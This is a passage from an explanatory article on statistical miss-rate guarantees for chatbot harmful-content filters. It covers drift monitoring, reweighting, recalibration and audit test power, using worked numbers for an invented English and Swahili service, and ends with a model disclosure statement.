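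Part of that 1.2-point rise could come from an increase in toxic comments rather than a higher miss rate. The researchers had set the threshold to catch at least 85% of toxic comments in the earlier data, and it still caught 84.5% in the later data. In their other test, a classifier trained on one dataset of comments missed 29% of the hate speech in a second dataset, which people had written to fool classifiers. The distance was 0.28, so the alarm again did not go off, though it would have at a slightly lower setting.

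Operators who have labels can detect risk violations directly. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift (2025)* tests each candidate threshold continuously and marks those that break the risk limit as unreliable. It uses the same kind of betting as the active-labelling method, but here the operator bets that the threshold is unsafe.

To monitor a 5% limit on the miss rate, the operator can start with a stake of 1, double it after each miss and multiply it by about 0.947 after each catch. As long as the miss rate stays at or below 5%, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. Reaching 20 takes an average of at least 145 harmful texts if the miss rate is 10% from the start, and at least 55 if it is 14.5%.

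Alarms take longest to go off for small groups because harmful texts from those groups arrive so slowly. Suppose annotators label a random tenth of the hypothetical service's 100,000 monthly texts. Each month they find about 190 harmful texts in English and 10 in Swahili.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest average wait for an alarm at a 10% miss rate | 23 days | 14.5 months |
| Shortest average wait at a 14.5% miss rate | 9 days | 5.5 months |
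| Time to collect 19 harmful texts | 3 days | 2 months |
| Time to collect 59 harmful texts | 9 days | 6 months |

Labelling every Swahili text would cut the longest wait to about six weeks, still twice as long as for English.

A long period of good performance before the drift delays an alarm further. After 200 harmful texts at a 5% miss rate, the stake has typically shrunk to about 0.04. If the miss rate then jumps to 10%, it takes about 160 more texts just to bring the stake back to 1. The operator can restart the betting every few months, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

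Monitors that need no labels can have a similar delay. Some rank each new score among all the scores seen so far, and *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out that post-change scores gradually enter this pool and start to look normal. Comparing new scores with a fixed reference set avoids this.

The operator can also use fewer human labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a model label most texts and use a few human labels to correct its average error. The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, but a model that reads Swahili badly won't reduce the number of Swahili labels much. The method also limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, without assumptions about how the data change.

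If the monitor tracks the share of all texts that are harmful and missed, a surge in attacks can raise an alarm even when the miss rate stays the same. The operator can instead assign a loss of 0.95 to each missed harmful text, −0.05 to each caught one and 0 to each harmless one. The average loss is then above zero only when the miss rate is above 5%.

Zhang and colleagues average the risk since monitoring began, so their alarm is also slow to detect a rise after a long period of low risk. If the miss rate is 5% for a year and then jumps to 15%, the running average takes three months to reach 7%.

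### Reweighting old examples

Reweighting avoids new labels by giving more weight to old examples that resemble current texts. It requires knowing what has changed.

The simplest version handles a change in the mix of groups. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* sets one threshold for everyone. For a filter, this would be the highest threshold at which

q₁ × (misses in group 1 ÷ n₁) + q₂ × (misses in group 2 ÷ n₂) + …

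is at most α. Here q_g is group g's current share of the harmful texts, and the misses are those among its n_g calibration examples. The expected miss rate over the new mix can exceed α by at most the largest value of q_g/n_g.

In the invented service, with 1,900 English and 100 Swahili examples, doubling the Swahili share to 10% allows an excess of only 0.1 percentage points. With two Swahili examples, the allowed excess would be 5 points, regardless of the number of English examples. In a simulation designed as a worst case, with one example in one group and 100 in each of the others, the method lost about as much coverage as when every group had only one. In ordinary problems, the loss probably depends more on the average group size.

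An operator that sets a separate threshold for each group doesn't need this repair. It is most useful when many groups are too small to have their own thresholds, but then it controls only their average miss rate. The formula also requires each language's share of the harmful texts, which the operator can find only from labeled texts, and this is harder than counting the languages in current traffic.

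Reweighting by group also misses changes within groups. Lee, Jung and Hong (2026), in *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction*, use old health surveys to predict cholesterol levels in the current US population. They reweight people by continuous measurements as well as by group, because in simulations, methods that use groups alone could cover far too many or too few people. They also warn that estimating the weights can weaken the guarantee.

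A filter operator could give more weight to calibration examples of veiled threats if these threats had become more common. However, Aldirawi and colleagues note that large weights may require larger calibration samples. If one example can count as five, a Hoeffding-type bound needs up to 25 times as many examples. Weighting cannot help with new slang that is absent from the old texts.

### Giving recent examples more weight

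Non-exchangeable conformal risk control does not require knowing what has changed. The operator gives each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and picks the highest threshold t at which

(w₁L₁(t) + … + wₙLₙ(t) + B) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1) ≤ α.

When every weight is 1, the weighted rule is the same as the ordinary rule. In a test on simulated data that changed over time, Farinhas and colleagues multiplied the weight by 0.99 for each step back, so older examples counted less.

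The expected loss can exceed α by a weighted average of distances, one for each calibration example. Each distance measures how much the probability distribution of the whole sequence changes if that example swaps places with the new text. If the texts are independent, it is at most twice the distance between the populations the two texts come from.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 harmful texts, and the population changed by a distance of 0.1 before the last 50 of them. The bound then allows the miss rate to exceed its target by 19 percentage points with equal weights, or by 12 with the 0.99 weights. Both excesses are large for a 5% target, and the operator usually wouldn't know the distance.

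Giving older examples less weight also reduces the effective sample size. With weights of 0.99, 0.99², and so on, the total stays below 99 however many examples are collected. A 1% target requires a total weight of at least 99, so the filter would always block everything. The same happens with a factor of 0.95 at a 5% target.

### Checking and recalibrating repeatedly

Operators often want to update a threshold as labels come in. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* proves that this breaks the usual high-probability guarantee. A correction for a single sample size holds with 95% confidence at any one update, but if the updates continue indefinitely, some thresholds are certain to have a miss rate above the target.

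The method uses a larger safety margin that holds for all sample sizes at once. For a 5% target and 95% confidence, its formula requires at least 138 harmful texts to give a usable threshold, compared with 59 for a single calibration. With 1,000 texts, it allows 25 calibration misses instead of 38, so the filter must be stricter. The paper also proves that no margin of this kind can shrink at a faster rate.

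This guarantee permits repeated checking, but it assumes that all examples come from one unchanging population. A version that handles drift requires knowing exactly how much more or less common each kind of text has become.

If the operator does not know this, only recalibrating on fresh texts can restore the full guarantee. Rahman and colleagues note that recalibration removes the distance term from the bound. But it requires a full new sample, because only the fresh texts represent the current population.

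Adding a few fresh texts to the old ones is not enough. Suppose 10% of harmful texts are now of a new kind that scores lower than everything else. The operator combines 100 old examples with 19 fresh ones, about two of which are of the new kind. For a 5% target, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score, so the filter still misses every text of the new kind, and its overall miss rate is about 13%. Calibrating on the 19 fresh texts alone would lower the expected miss rate to 5%, but the filter would block more harmless text.

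Collecting 19 fresh Swahili texts takes two months, so if slang changes every month, the Swahili threshold will always be out of date. Splitting the group further makes it harder to keep up with drift.

### What an auditor should ask for

A claim such as "at most 5% in every language" leaves out most of what an auditor needs to check it. The operator should be able to supply the following.

1. **How the examples were drawn.** The auditor should look for a random sample that includes texts the filter let through. If one conversation supplied several examples, they may be too alike to count separately. Rahman and colleagues suggest keeping one at random from each agent run, and the same would work for conversations.
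2. **The number of harmful examples in each group, n_g.** With this number and the sorted scores, the auditor can recompute every threshold.
3. **The kind of guarantee.** The operator should state whether the bound holds in expectation or with high probability, and whether the confidence level covers one group or all of them together.
4. **The fallback rules.** The auditor should find out what happens to a group with too few examples. If the filter uses another group's threshold, the operator cannot claim a bound for the small group. For users in several groups, Aldirawi and Guo offer two valid methods, and the auditor should check that the service runs the one the operator calibrated.
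5. **The calibration date.** The auditor should compare it with the dates of later changes to the filter, the chatbot and the countries served.
6. **The over-blocking rate in each group.** The harmless texts in the same random sample are enough to estimate it.

The auditor also needs the rule for labelling a text as harmful and the classifier that assigns the groups. A test that uses a different rule or classifier measures a miss rate that the guarantee does not cover.

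### Testing a 5% promise

Suppose an auditor draws 100 fresh harmful texts from a group with a promised miss rate of 5% and flags the filter if it misses 10 or more. If the true miss rate is exactly 5%, the chance of a false alarm is 2.8%. If the true rate has doubled to 10%, the auditor detects the increase only 55% of the time.

The table compares this test with a smaller and a larger one. The last column gives the chance of detecting the earlier example of drift, in which the miss rate rose to 14.5%.

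| Fresh harmful texts | Flag at | False alarm at 5% | Detects 10% | Detects 14.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 misses | 1.6% | 13% | 33% |
| 100 | 10 misses | 2.8% | 55% | 93% |
| 200 | 17 misses | 2.4% | 79% | over 99% |

If 2% of a group's texts are harmful, the three tests require reading about 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 texts. Twenty harmful texts are enough to set a threshold for a 5% target miss rate, but they provide almost no evidence of whether the filter meets that target.

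Passing the test is weak evidence that the filter meets its guarantee. A filter that misses nine of the 100 texts passes, but the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 15%. To confirm a rate below 5% with 95% confidence, the auditor would need a stricter test, such as requiring no misses among 59 texts.

Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 groups that all have a true miss rate of 5%, the chance of flagging at least one is 44%. Flagging a group only when it has 13 or more misses brings that chance below 5%, but the test then detects a doubled miss rate in a given group only 20% of the time.

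### What a failed test refutes

An audit measures the miss rate of the one threshold in use. A high-probability guarantee concerns that threshold, while a guarantee in expectation concerns the miss rate averaged over calibration sets. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that a guarantee in expectation has "no failure-rate parameter".

Suppose two operators each calibrate correctly on 100 harmful texts with a 5% target, and nothing has drifted. The first wants a guarantee in expectation and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. Averaged over possible calibration sets, this operator fails the 100-text audit 8% of the time, and would fail 16% of the time with only 19 calibration texts. The second wants 95% confidence, so it uses the second-lowest score and fails only 0.5% of the time.

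A failed audit is therefore much harder to reconcile with the high-probability claim. The calibration could still be one of the 5% that the claim allows to go wrong, or the test sample could have been unlucky. But if further tests confirm that the miss rate is too high, the threshold does not meet the promised limit and the operator has to replace it. An operator who promised a 5% miss rate in expectation could have an equally bad threshold, and the promise could still be true.

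To test a guarantee in expectation, the auditor needs several independent calibrations, which an operator with 20 groups already has. If each group has 100 calibration texts and the auditor tests 100 fresh texts from each, the average miss rate over the groups should be about 5%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. An average above 6.4% would more likely be due to drift or a calibration mistake than to chance.

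### A model statement

Rahman and colleagues use the word "certificate" only for bounds that hold under exchangeability or after recalibration. If the data have shifted but the thresholds have not been updated, they report only that the system stayed within its limit in tests. An operator can follow the same rule. An accurate statement for an invented service could read:

> From January to March 2026, we drew 5,000 texts at random from those our classifier labels as Swahili, including texts that our filter let through. Three Swahili speakers read each text, and we counted it as harmful if at least two of them did. This gave 100 harmful texts. We set the Swahili threshold for version 4 of our filter at the fifth-lowest of their scores. If new harmful texts resemble those from early 2026, the chance that the filter misses the next one is at most 5%, averaged over the samples we could have drawn.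 The miss rate at the threshold we actually use may be higher. If the texts are also independent, there was a 44% chance that our sample would put it above 5% and a 2% chance that it would put it above 10%. The filter also blocked 441 of the 4,900 harmless texts (9%). The 5% limit does not apply separately to each dialect, topic or user. It does not cover Swahili texts that our classifier labels as another language, people who try repeatedly, or wording invented to get past the filter. We have too few examples in Comorian to set a threshold, so Comorian texts get the Swahili threshold without a guarantee. Every three months, we test the filter on 100 new harmful Swahili texts. If it misses ten or more, we withdraw this statement and recalibrate. If the miss rate doubles to 10%, the filter will still pass this test almost half the time. We also recalibrate whenever we change the filter or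 the chatbot.
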